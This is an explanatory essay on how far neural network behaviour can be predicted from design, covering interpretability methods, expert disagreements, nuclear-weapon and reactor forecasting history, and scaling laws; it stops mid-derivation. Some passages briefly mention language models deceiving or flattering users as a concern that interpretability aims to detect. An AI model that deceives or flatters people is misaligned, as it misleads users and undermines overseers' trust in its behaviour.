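# How well neural network internals can be understood and predicted from design

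## What it would mean to predict a neural network from its design

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. People choose the form of the function and the data it learns from, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks with billions or even trillions of these numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers have no idea how to choose good values for them in advance. How much, then, can the designers of such a system predict about what it will do, either before training or afterwards, when they can see all the numbers?

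### From a neuron to a language model

The smallest working part is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the total, usually after some simple bend such as replacing a negative total with zero:

$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer of 4,000 neurons that each take 4,000 inputs has 16 million weights. The weights and constants like $b$ are together called parameters, and they stay fixed after training. The outputs $h$ are called activations, and they change with every input.

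Training starts from random weights and a loss, an error score. For a language model the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Gradient descent, the standard training rule, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

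Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $L$ the loss, $\nabla L$ the list of slopes, and $\eta$ the step size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of a deep learning system: the architecture (the form of the function), the data, the task that the loss expresses, and the learning rule with its starting weights. A network's design consists of these four choices and its size.

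A toy example shows how the rule works and where prediction gets hard. A network with one weight, $f(x) = wx$, is trained on a single example, in which the input 2 should give 6. The loss is the squared error, $(2w-6)^2$. At $w = 1$ the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so with $\eta = 0.05$ the next weight is 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. More steps bring the weight to 3, as anyone could have worked out beforehand. A network with two weights in a row, $f(x) = w_1w_2x$, fits the example perfectly whenever their product is 3. If training starts from 1 and 1, small steps end near 1.73 and 1.73; if it starts from 2 and 0.5, they end near 2.33 and 1.29. Both trained networks compute $3x$, so a designer who doesn't know the starting point can predict the behaviour exactly but not the individual weights. In real networks the behaviour is harder to predict too, because a low loss on the training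 data leaves a lot open about inputs that look different.

A computer generates a network's starting weights, so they can be known. Anyone who has those weights, the design and the order of the training data can work out the finished network, apart from rounding errors, but they would do this by training it. To be meaningful, a prediction from design has to be made before training, using a shorter method than training itself.

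Today's language models are nearly all transformers, an architecture that handles text as follows. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of (typically) thousands of numbers. That vector then runs through the layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}) + \text{neurons}(\dots)$$

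The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The neurons then process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and it is a natural place to look for what the network has computed so far.

Interpretability researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses the common assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. Under this assumption, each feature has a fixed list of numbers $d$. Multiplying $d$ and the activations $x$ entry by entry and summing gives a large total when the property is present and a small one when it is absent. A direction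 can involve thousands of neurons, so no single neuron has to represent anything by itself. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to store more features than they have neurons.

### Every number, and what the numbers do

Researchers with access to a trained model can read every weight and record every activation it produces on a given prompt. Quanta Magazine likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers still aren't an explanation.

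*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels at which one can study an information-processing machine: its goal (what it computes and why), its algorithm (the steps it follows and the representations it uses), and its implementation (how the hardware carries out those steps). People know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, which is matrix multiplication on chips, but they mostly lack an understanding of the other two levels. For example, a clerk working by hand at ten seconds per operation could calculate the correct next token of a model with eight billion weights in about 5,000 years, and might still have no idea why the model produced that token.

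Engineers understood older software such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, much better than anyone understands neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this comparison in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number inside the program or generated by running it, and could have predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. The engineers would never have included a part whose function they didn't know. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that work on language models is less than a thousandth of the way to this level of understanding, though they admit they did not calculate the figure.

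The comparison is fair about meaning, but it doesn't show that understanding a system's parts lets someone predict what the whole system will do. Deep Blue's builders could not have predicted its moves against Kasparov without running the search.

### Four kinds of knowledge

"Understanding a network" therefore covers at least four things that people can have separately.

Prediction before training uses only the design, as with the answer $w = 3$ above. For a language model, this would mean calculating from the architecture and the training text that the trained system will be able to add three-digit numbers, or that it will flatter its users.

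Engineers can also predict a large network's properties before training it by extrapolating from smaller versions, but this method relies on measurement. They train a series of small networks by the same recipe, plot some quantity against size, and extend the curve. They don't need to know why the curve has its shape, but their prediction may be wrong if something changes between the sizes they measured and the size they build.

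Explaining a finished network means describing how its weights produce its behaviour. A good explanation holds up on new inputs and correctly describes what happens if someone alters part of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is faithful in their stronger, explanatory sense only if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. For example, two pupils can both get 300 for 25 × 12, one by long multiplication and the other by working out 100 × 3. A description of the first pupil's method would give the second pupil's answer but not the steps that led to it.

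Detecting a state while the network runs is a more modest goal. The aim is to determine from the activations whether some condition currently holds, such as whether the model is processing a false statement. Just as a thermometer detects fever without a theory of infection, such a detector can be useful to people who can't explain the state it detects. But they need a reason to think it will stay accurate in conditions where nobody has checked it.

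### How researchers look inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to get the third kind of knowledge by reverse-engineering the computation that a trained network's weights carry out. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps. Researchers first decompose the network into parts that they can study one at a time. They then describe each part by hypothesizing its role in the computation. Finally, they validate the description by testing predictions that could turn out to be false. All three steps can go wrong. Single neurons, the parts a programmer would pick first, are often poor units to study, and a description that sounds right may fit only the examples that suggested it.

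Probing comes at the network from the other end. The researcher picks a property in advance, such as whether a sentence is true, collects activations for many true and many false sentences, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart. In the usual version the probe learns one direction and a threshold. High accuracy on fresh sentences means that the activations carry information about truth. It does not mean that the network uses that information; as Sharkey and colleagues stress, what a probe finds is a correlation. (Sentences about a famous city might be true more often than others in the collection, in which case the probe may have learned to spot famous cities.)

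Researchers test for cause by changing an activation or a weight and observing the effect on the output. A common method is to copy activations from one run to another. Suppose one prompt calls for the answer "Rome" and another for "Paris". The researcher records the activations at one place in the network during the first prompt, then pastes them into the same place during the second. If the answer changes to "Rome", that place carries something the network uses to choose the city. Researchers can also amplify or suppress a feature. Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, and Claude began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

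A demonstration by the research lab Transluce, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe with some admiration, shows decomposition, description and validation on a small scale. Language models of the time tended to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce studied a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and treated each position where an activation can appear as a separate part. For every position, the team gathered the text that made it most active and had another AI summarize that text in English. When the model gave its wrong answer, the summaries for some of the most active positions mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates, or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The team suppressed those activations, and the model answered correctly.

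The successful correction is better evidence than the summaries alone, because it could have failed. But it was tested on only one question, and it doesn't show how the model compares decimals when it gets them right. Yudkowsky applauded at the demo, but remarks that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

Interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine reports cases where researchers had strong evidence that a concept was stored in one part of a model, yet could change the model's knowledge of it by editing another. Some models contain several independent groups of components that do the same job. In others, when researchers switched a part off, components elsewhere took over its function. So even if switching a part off has no visible effect, that part may have been performing the function beforehand. And a successful edit shows that a part can influence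 a behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally comes from there.

### Grown, solved, or merely complicated

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the first people to try to reverse-engineer neural networks systematically, often says that they are grown more than they are built. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, repeats the phrase and compares the designer to a gardener who chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis. These choices roughly determine where the plant will grow, but its exact shape is unpredictable and hard to explain even afterwards. Amodei concludes that because developers don't understand the internal mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviours and so struggle to rule them out.

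Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Amodei about the current problem but are less optimistic about solving it. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, and they find it hard to see how it could catch up while each generation of models adds complexity. Neither side gives a basis for its numbers.

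In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that although safety advocates often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not name the advancements. The signatories of the statement to the President included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim to a US Senate forum. In his submission to the forum, *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he also warned against regulation driven by "doomsday" predictions.

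Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the claim was false. Casado later conceded under questioning that it wasn't true. Carmack said he hadn't proofread what he signed, called it "clearly incorrect", and said he didn't much care about the issue. Despite these individual admissions, Yudkowsky and Soares know of no correction sent to either government. The claim is still false. In April 2026, even Simon and colleagues, who are optimists, called the understanding of deep learning "primitive".

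Simon and colleagues are optimistic for a different reason. "The central challenge is not opacity, but complexity," they write. Nothing about the learning process is hidden, because the update rule is explicit and an experimenter can record every weight, activation and slope during training, which few other sciences can match. The difficulty is that millions of quantities change together and affect one another. Physicists are familiar with this situation and often deal with it by finding laws for averages. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats complexity as a major source of opacity, but the two papers mostly differ over what the word means. Simon and colleagues use "opacity" to mean that something is out of sight, while the other paper uses it to mean that researchers can't follow what they see. That paper names three features of complex systems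 that limit understanding: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and dependence on context. The two-weight network above already has the last two in a mild form, because how far $w_1$ moves in a step depends on the current value of $w_2$, and each step changes the slopes for the next.

A further objection is that talk of mystery excuses the industry too easily. *The Black Box Myth*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that the general reason a chatbot produces alarming text is known: it responds to text by generating similar text. This seems right as a general account, and the article accepts that the workings of the connected neurons are a real black box. But many continuations are "similar" to any given prompt, some harmless and some not, and the general account does not identify which one a model will produce.

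The substantive disagreement is about how much detail is enough. Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse, aggregate quantities and say it should not try to describe everything, but they hope it will give AI safety work firmer foundations. Amodei worries about particular behaviours in particular models, such as a tendency to deceive. He counts snowflakes among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. Physics explains why a snowflake has six arms, but it doesn't give the outline of any one flake. A theory of aggregate quantities could warn of deception before training starts if deception depends on broad facts about data and training. If it depends instead on details that vary from one training run to the next, developers will have to find it in the finished network.

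## Nuclear devices: how far their behaviour was calculated in advance

Critics of AI development sometimes cite nuclear engineers as people who understood what they were building. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give ten reasons why superintelligent AI would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. The sixth is that nobody understands AI nearly as well as engineers understand nuclear weapons. They write that engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a weapon will be before they build it, and know exactly what concentration of fissile material will set off the chain reaction.

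Someone remarked on Twitter that the first nuclear weapons worked on the first try even though their makers couldn't do any experiments. Yudkowsky replied that the makers knew what they were doing and had predicted, precisely and analytically, the outcome and each step leading to it.

The claim about 1945 is much bolder than the one about engineers today, which includes the word "roughly". Historians and the weapons laboratories have published enough forecasts and results to check both claims.

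### The multiplication factor

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these go on to split other atoms. The multiplication factor, $k$, is the average number of new splittings (fissions) that each fission causes. If a reaction starts with $N_0$ fissions and $k$ stays the same, then after $n$ generations the number is

$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

At $k = 1$ the reaction holds steady. After 1,000 generations, 37% of it remains at $k = 0.999$, while it has grown by a factor of 2.7 at 1.001 and about 21,000 at 1.01. An error of 1% in $k$, which would be respectable in most branches of engineering, can therefore be the difference between a reaction that dies away and one that nobody can stop.

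Yudkowsky and Soares's best example of a successful prediction is the first reactor, which they describe in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team stacked uranium and graphite under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. On 2 December Fermi ordered a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, pulled out another twelve inches. He said beforehand that this time the radioactivity would keep climbing and not level off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down.

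During those minutes $k$ was 1.0006. At that value a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so each generation lasted around a tenth of a second, which is very slow for a nuclear reaction. It was slow because about 0.65% of the neutrons come from the decaying fragments, seconds or even minutes after fission. As long as $k$ exceeds 1 by less than this share, the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, and people have time to respond. Above that, the prompt neutrons, which are released at the moment of fission, are enough by themselves. A prompt generation in a graphite pile lasts about a thousandth of a second, so if the prompt neutrons alone gave a factor of 1.01, the reaction would grow 21,000-fold every second. This would wreck the pile, though with far less force than a bomb. Fermi knew about the late neutrons, and he stopped raising $k$ when its excess over 1 was still less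 than a tenth of the 0.65% limit.

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute Fermi's success to having "predicted the rules in advance". He did know the rules in advance, but he got the numbers from measurement. His group had built a long series of smaller piles, none able to sustain a reaction, and measured how neutrons multiplied in each. They kept counting neutrons as the big pile grew, and on the day of the experiment Fermi withdrew the rod in stages, checking the count after each one. His forecast was therefore better founded than an extrapolation from small versions without a theory. Someone who had only watched the smaller piles would have seen every one level off and might well have expected the next to do the same. Fermi knew from theory that the behaviour would change at $k = 1$, and he used his measurements to work out when the pile would reach that point.

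Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fermi could still have been wrong. The pile ran at such low power that it would not have revealed any effect that depends on a high rate of fission. They write that America would now have a "Chicago Exclusion Zone" if some unknown effect of that kind had pushed $k$ up to 1.02 faster than a person could dump in emergency cadmium.

### Xenon at Hanford

An unforeseen effect of just this kind did turn up less than two years later. Fortunately it pushed $k$ down.

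The first full-size reactor for making plutonium, at Hanford in Washington State, started up in late September 1944. It ran well for a few hours, but then its power began to fall, even though the operators kept withdrawing control rods. Within a day the reaction had stopped. Some hours later it started again, and when the operators raised the power, the same thing happened.

The timing gave the cause away. Among the products of fission is iodine-135, which decays with a half-life of under seven hours into xenon-135, which in turn decays with a half-life of about nine. The physicist John Wheeler and his colleagues worked out that the xenon must be swallowing neutrons on an enormous scale. Leaving out a small amount that fission produces directly, the quantity of xenon $X$ changes like this:

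$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \lambda_I I - \lambda_X X - \sigma\phi X$$

Iodine $I$ decays into xenon at the rate $\lambda_I$. Xenon disappears by its own decay at the rate $\lambda_X$, and also by absorbing neutrons, at a rate that depends on the density of the neutron stream $\phi$ and on the cross section $\sigma$, the effective target area that a nucleus presents for a given reaction. Physicists mostly have to measure cross sections because theory isn't good enough to predict them. They understood the equation in 1944, but nobody had measured $\sigma$ for xenon-135. It turned out to be in the millions of barns, and a single barn ($10^{-24}$ square centimetres) is already a fairly large target for a nucleus. The effect had not shown up in Chicago Pile-1, which ran at about half a watt on its first day, whereas Hanford's designers were aiming for 250 million watts.

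Spare fuel channels saved the reactor. DuPont, which built it, had insisted on about a third more channels than the physicists' calculations called for, and filling the extra ones raised $k$ enough to overcome the xenon. DuPont's engineers hadn't foreseen the poisoning, but had wanted a margin in case the physicists might have missed something.

Operators now routinely include xenon in their calculations and predict the state of a reactor's core before they start it. The standard US specifications for pressurized-water reactors require the measured reactivity, a measure of how far $k$ is from 1, to agree with the prediction to within 1% after each refuelling. That is excellent by the standards of 1942, and operators often do better, but 1% is more than the 0.65% that separates a controllable reaction from an uncontrollable one. This is one reason operators approach $k = 1$ in small steps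 and watch the neutron count, much as Fermi did, even on a type of reactor that people have started thousands of times.

### Trinity

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, is much weaker evidence that a device's behaviour can be calculated in advance. According to Atomic Archive's *Countdown*, a history of the final weeks before the test, the organizers planned their measurements for a yield of between 100 and 10,000 tons of TNT and their safety arrangements for up to 20,000 tons. As late as 10 July, they thought the most probable yield was 4,000 tons.

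The official figure after the test was 18.6 kilotons (thousands of tons), which Los Alamos and the Atomic Energy Commission raised to 21 in 1963. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) reports that Los Alamos chemists reanalysed glass from the test site in 2021 and arrived at 24.8 ± 2 kilotons. The forecast made six days before the test was too low by a factor of six compared with the newest value, and the explosion was probably larger than the safety arrangements had allowed for. The revisions also show how hard it was to measure the result. Fermi estimated 10 kilotons from how far scraps of paper moved when he dropped them as the blast wave passed.

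The scientists' betting pool is better known than the official forecast of 4,000 tons, but the pool was a game, and the forecast is a fairer measure of what the theorists could calculate. Guesses in the pool ranged from under 1 kiloton to Edward Teller's 45, and most were low. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, reputedly chose 200 tons. The physicist I. I. Rabi won with 18 kilotons. According to Atomic Archive, he picked that number only because the low ones were taken; according to a Los Alamos technical report, *Trinity*, he bought the last number available. Neither account has him choosing it on the basis of physics. Both the pool and the forecast show that almost everybody expected a much smaller explosion than the one that occurred.

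The people closest to the device disagreed about which parts of the work to trust. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the explosives, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's interview collection *Enormous Uncertainties* that he was sure his division's work would function but had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' yield calculations. The physicists held the opposite view. Kistiakowsky bet on a yield of about one kiloton, and staked several hundred dollars against Oppenheimer's ten that the explosives would work and produce some nuclear reaction. The explosives worked, but his yield estimate was wrong. Shortly before the test, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, reviewed what was and wasn't known about the bomb, and Frederick Reines, who was listening, came away feeling that they didn't know anything.

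The scientists predicted the uranium bomb's yield much more accurately. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2020) that they expected at least 5 kilotons and probably around 15. The bomb was dropped on Hiroshima without a full test and yielded about 15. Wellerstein explains that they could confirm the principles of this simpler weapon separately, whereas the plutonium bomb needed many things to go right at once. Before Trinity, they had wrongly expected the uranium bomb to be the more powerful of the two.

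The Trinity test allowed Oppenheimer to estimate odds instead of guessing. A week later, he gave a 12% chance that the first plutonium bomb used in combat would perform below its best, a 6% chance that it would yield under 5,000 tons and a 2% chance that it would yield under 1,000. But these odds excluded component failure, which Wellerstein points out was the main uncertainty, because the bomb had many components and any of them could fail.

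Yudkowsky's bolder claim therefore doesn't fit Trinity. The physicists correctly predicted a chain reaction, which was impressive for something nobody had ever seen. But they did not predict its size, and some weren't sure it would happen at all. The remark he was answering is also wrong, because the project ran experiments constantly. Its staff measured nuclear constants, tested components, and rehearsed the whole event with 100 tons of ordinary explosive.

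Physicists calculated whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Emilio Segrè, who was at the test, told interviewers that his colleagues had tried every possible hypothesis and found no chance of it. He stayed nervous, because "you calculate everything, and then something happens that you never dreamed of." A colleague asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check the arithmetic, which appeared to be correct. But Hamming worried about the cross sections of oxygen and nitrogen, which he couldn't vouch for because nobody could run experiments at the energies involved.

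### Operation Castle

By 1954 American designers had carried out nine more years of tests and were working on thermonuclear weapons, in which a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light nuclei. Operation Castle was a series of six tests in the Pacific. The table gives their yields in megatons (millions of tons of TNT).

| Shot, 1954 | Forecast before the series | Forecast revised after Bravo | Actual yield |
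|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1 March | 6 | none | 15 |
| Romeo, 27 March | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Koon, 7 April | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| Union, 26 April | 3–4 | 5–10 | 6.9 |
| Yankee, 5 May | 8 (for a different device, later replaced) | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Nectar, 14 May | 1.8 | 1–3 | 1.7 |

Only Nectar's yield came close to its original forecast. Bravo, Romeo and Union yielded roughly two to three times as much as predicted, and Koon produced about a ninth of what its designers expected. J. Carson Mark, who headed theoretical design at Los Alamos, had warned that Bravo might "go big", by which he meant up to 20% above the calculated yield. The actual excess was 150%, more than seven times the margin he had allowed.

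The planners used Bravo's result to revise their forecasts for later tests. They doubled the forecast for Romeo, which brought it much nearer the actual yield, and widened the one for Union into a range that turned out to contain the yield. They also raised the forecast for Koon, which then fizzled. Koon came from the rival laboratory at Livermore and had a markedly different design. Bravo's result evidently improved the forecasts for related devices but made the one for Koon worse.

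The mistake harmed people in the area. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) reports that radioactive powder fell on Rongelap Atoll about five hours after the explosion. Many inhabitants took it for snow, and some played in it and ate it. The fallout covered about 7,000 square miles and overexposed an estimated 665 people in the Marshall Islands to radiation. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat some 80 miles to the east, and one of the 23 crew died.

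For decades, the standard explanation of Bravo's unexpectedly large yield was that the designers had overlooked a reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When neutrons strike lithium-6, they produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, although fast neutrons make tritium from it too. On this account, the equations were right but an input was missing. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story this way, as do well-known histories of the hydrogen bomb and some of Los Alamos's internal documents.

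Bates and Chadwick of Los Alamos say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024) that this explanation is false. When they and their colleagues simulated Bravo with the laboratory's modern codes, the lithium-7 reactions contributed little to the yield. At their request, Peter Rambo ran an independent check with Livermore's codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect another weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations of state, which describe how materials respond to extreme pressure and heat. Few documents survive from the time, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

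Nobody seems to have established at the time that the error in the lithium-7 data caused the error in Bravo's predicted yield. People understandably believed it did, because the designers had poor data on lithium-7 and the estimate of its tritium production rose more than sixfold just after the test. Lithium-6 had long been well measured. Physicists in the 1930s put its cross section for absorbing slow neutrons at 900 barns, and the modern value is 938. But one of the first published papers on lithium-7's reactions with fast neutrons came out on the day of Bravo, and it gave a cross section of 0.05 barns for producing tritium, though for only one of the possible routes. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 0.325 barns, close to today's 0.302.

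Outsiders can't rerun the weapons codes, so they have to rely on two laboratories for the new result. The other Castle shots give it some independent support. Union's fuel contained hardly any lithium-7, yet it yielded about twice its forecast. Romeo's fuel was mostly lithium-7 and its yield exceeded the forecast by the most, as the old lithium-7 explanation would suggest, but that explanation can't account for Union. Something else probably made the forecasts too low for the whole family of devices.

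This makes Bravo a weaker example of good equations with one missing number, but more relevant to neural networks. For most of seventy years, experts gave as the cause a mechanism that was real, acted in the right direction and had a plausible history. The evidence against this explanation came from calculating how much the mechanism contributed. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they find a part of a network that seems to explain a behaviour.

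### Weapons since the tests stopped

The United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests before stopping in 1992. According to a 2014 Brookings account, it had by then relied on advanced simulations for more than twenty years to judge whether its weapons would still work. These simulations seem to be the strongest evidence that engineers can calculate a weapon's power, but they depend heavily on the old tests. The codes contain approximations and uncertain constants, and their developers tuned them to reproduce the results of real explosions. They are most trustworthy for weapons that resemble the tested ones.

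Old tests can still yield new data. Hugh Selby, who leads radiochemical assessment at Los Alamos, told Hutterer that since testing stopped in 1992 his field has worked with measurements made before then, and that physicists still use the numbers in modern calculations. The reanalysis of Trinity tried to improve those numbers. Fission produces short-lived isotopes of zirconium, which had all decayed into stable molybdenum within two years. Because molybdenum also occurs naturally, a team under Susan Hanson had to subtract what was already in the desert and look for a shift of a few hundredths of a percent in the proportions of its isotopes. From this shift they calculated how many plutonium atoms had split 76 years earlier.

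Because the laboratories can't check a simulation by detonating the weapon, they also estimate how wrong it could be before the error mattered, using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each quantity that a weapon's working depends on, they estimate the margin $M$, which is the distance between the expected value and the value at which the weapon would fail, and the uncertainty $U$ in both values. They want the ratio $M/U$ to be comfortably above 1. For example, if a lift's cable is expected to hold 2,000 kilograms and the load never exceeds 1,200, the margin is 800. If the uncertainty is 200, the ratio is 4 and the lift is safe, even though nobody knows the cable's exact strength. If the uncertainty is 900, the ratio is below 1 and the lift is unsafe to use.

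The method requires people to state their doubts as numbers, but somebody has to estimate those numbers. An engineer can estimate the uncertainty in a constant that laboratories have measured several times. Estimating the uncertainty from an effect that nobody has thought of, such as xenon before 1944, is much harder, and Mark's 20% shows how badly a well-informed expert can misjudge such uncertainty.

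Social scientists who studied the weapons laboratories found that designers relied heavily on judgement as well as calculation. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore and argued in 1995 that much of their knowledge was tacit, meaning that they had learned it through practice and could not fully write it down. A designer had to know where a computer code could be trusted and which departures from a tested design were small enough to be safe. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design and testing stopped for long enough, nuclear weapons might to some extent be uninvented. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork at Livermore in the 1980s, saw tests as something like rites of passage, in which newcomers earned the trust of senior colleagues by predicting a result and having the explosion test their prediction.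 The designers had an interest in stressing experience while governments were discussing a test ban, but it would be odd for physicists to play down their own calculations unless they had found them inadequate.

### What made the predictions possible

The physicists of 1942, 1945 and 1954 had much the same basic theory of neutrons and nuclei, but their forecasts ranged from excellent to wrong by a factor of nine. Equations alone can't explain the difference. Fermi had measured his constants in the same materials he was using, and he approached the critical point slowly enough that he could stop. Modern reactor operators have those advantages and decades of records from similar cores. The Trinity designers had many of the constants but had never seen the parts work together. The Castle designers had test results, though mostly from other kinds of device. In the projects that survived failed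 calculations, such as Hanford, the engineers had left a margin.

Developers of neural networks are better off than the bomb designers in some of these respects. They know the equations exactly, can read every weight without measuring anything, and can test a model millions of times at little expense. But they mostly lack anything like $k$, a single quantity that sums up the state of the whole system and has a known value at which the system's behaviour changes. Without such a threshold, they cannot define a safety margin. Nuclear engineers also had an easier question to answer, because a bomb's yield is a single number, whereas anyone who wants to predict a language model in the same way must first choose which number to predict.

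## Scaling laws: predicting a network's error before training it

Developers of language models can forecast the loss better than any other number. For each token in a text, the model gives a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. In favourable cases, developers can estimate a large model's final loss to within 1% before training it.

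Researchers predict a network's error before training it by using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the losses of smaller models. The constants come from measurement, but the inputs are design choices, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

### The Hoffmann formula

The best-known scaling law has three terms:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

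$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the next word of a text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to more than 400 models, the largest with just over 16 billion parameters. They got $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The second and third terms are power laws, so doubling the parameters always cuts the second by 21%, and doubling the data always cuts the third by 18%.

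Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, then trained a larger model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For that design the formula gives

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so Gopher and Chinchilla took roughly the same amount of computation. According to the formula, using a quarter of Gopher's parameters raises the loss by 0.03, and training on more text lowers it by 0.09. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tests.

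The earlier *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reported that loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05, so that ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. They disagreed partly because of the learning rate, the step size in training, which engineers lower gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, and a run halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a run that was planned to stop there. Training on less text therefore looked worse than it was. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model of each recommended size with the same amount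 of computation, their 2.8-billion-parameter model ended with a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model that followed the earlier recommendation.

By then, companies had trained models with up to 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each. The older curves fitted their data well, but the small runs behind them differed from a well-planned large run in a detail that had seemed unimportant.

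The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing the loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers who expect many users often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run.

### Wrong constants and a good forecast

The constants in the formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 of the original runs. They didn't have the original data, so they read each model's size and computation from the position of a dot on a plot in the original paper, and its loss from the dot's colour.

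| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Loss for Chinchilla's design | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best tokens per parameter at that scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The constant $B$ grew fivefold, while the forecast for Chinchilla moved by less than 2%. A large $B$ with a large $\beta$ gives much the same curve over the measured range as a small $B$ with a small $\beta$, so the data barely distinguish them. (The standard error on the new $B$ is 1,293.)

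The 2% difference matters because most of the loss is the floor $E$, which no amount of training removes. With the original constants, developers would have to triple Chinchilla's training computation to lower its loss by 0.04, the difference between the two forecasts.

The design advice changed even more. On a fixed budget, 1% fewer parameters pays for about 1% more text. The best design is therefore the one where a 1% change in either is worth the same:

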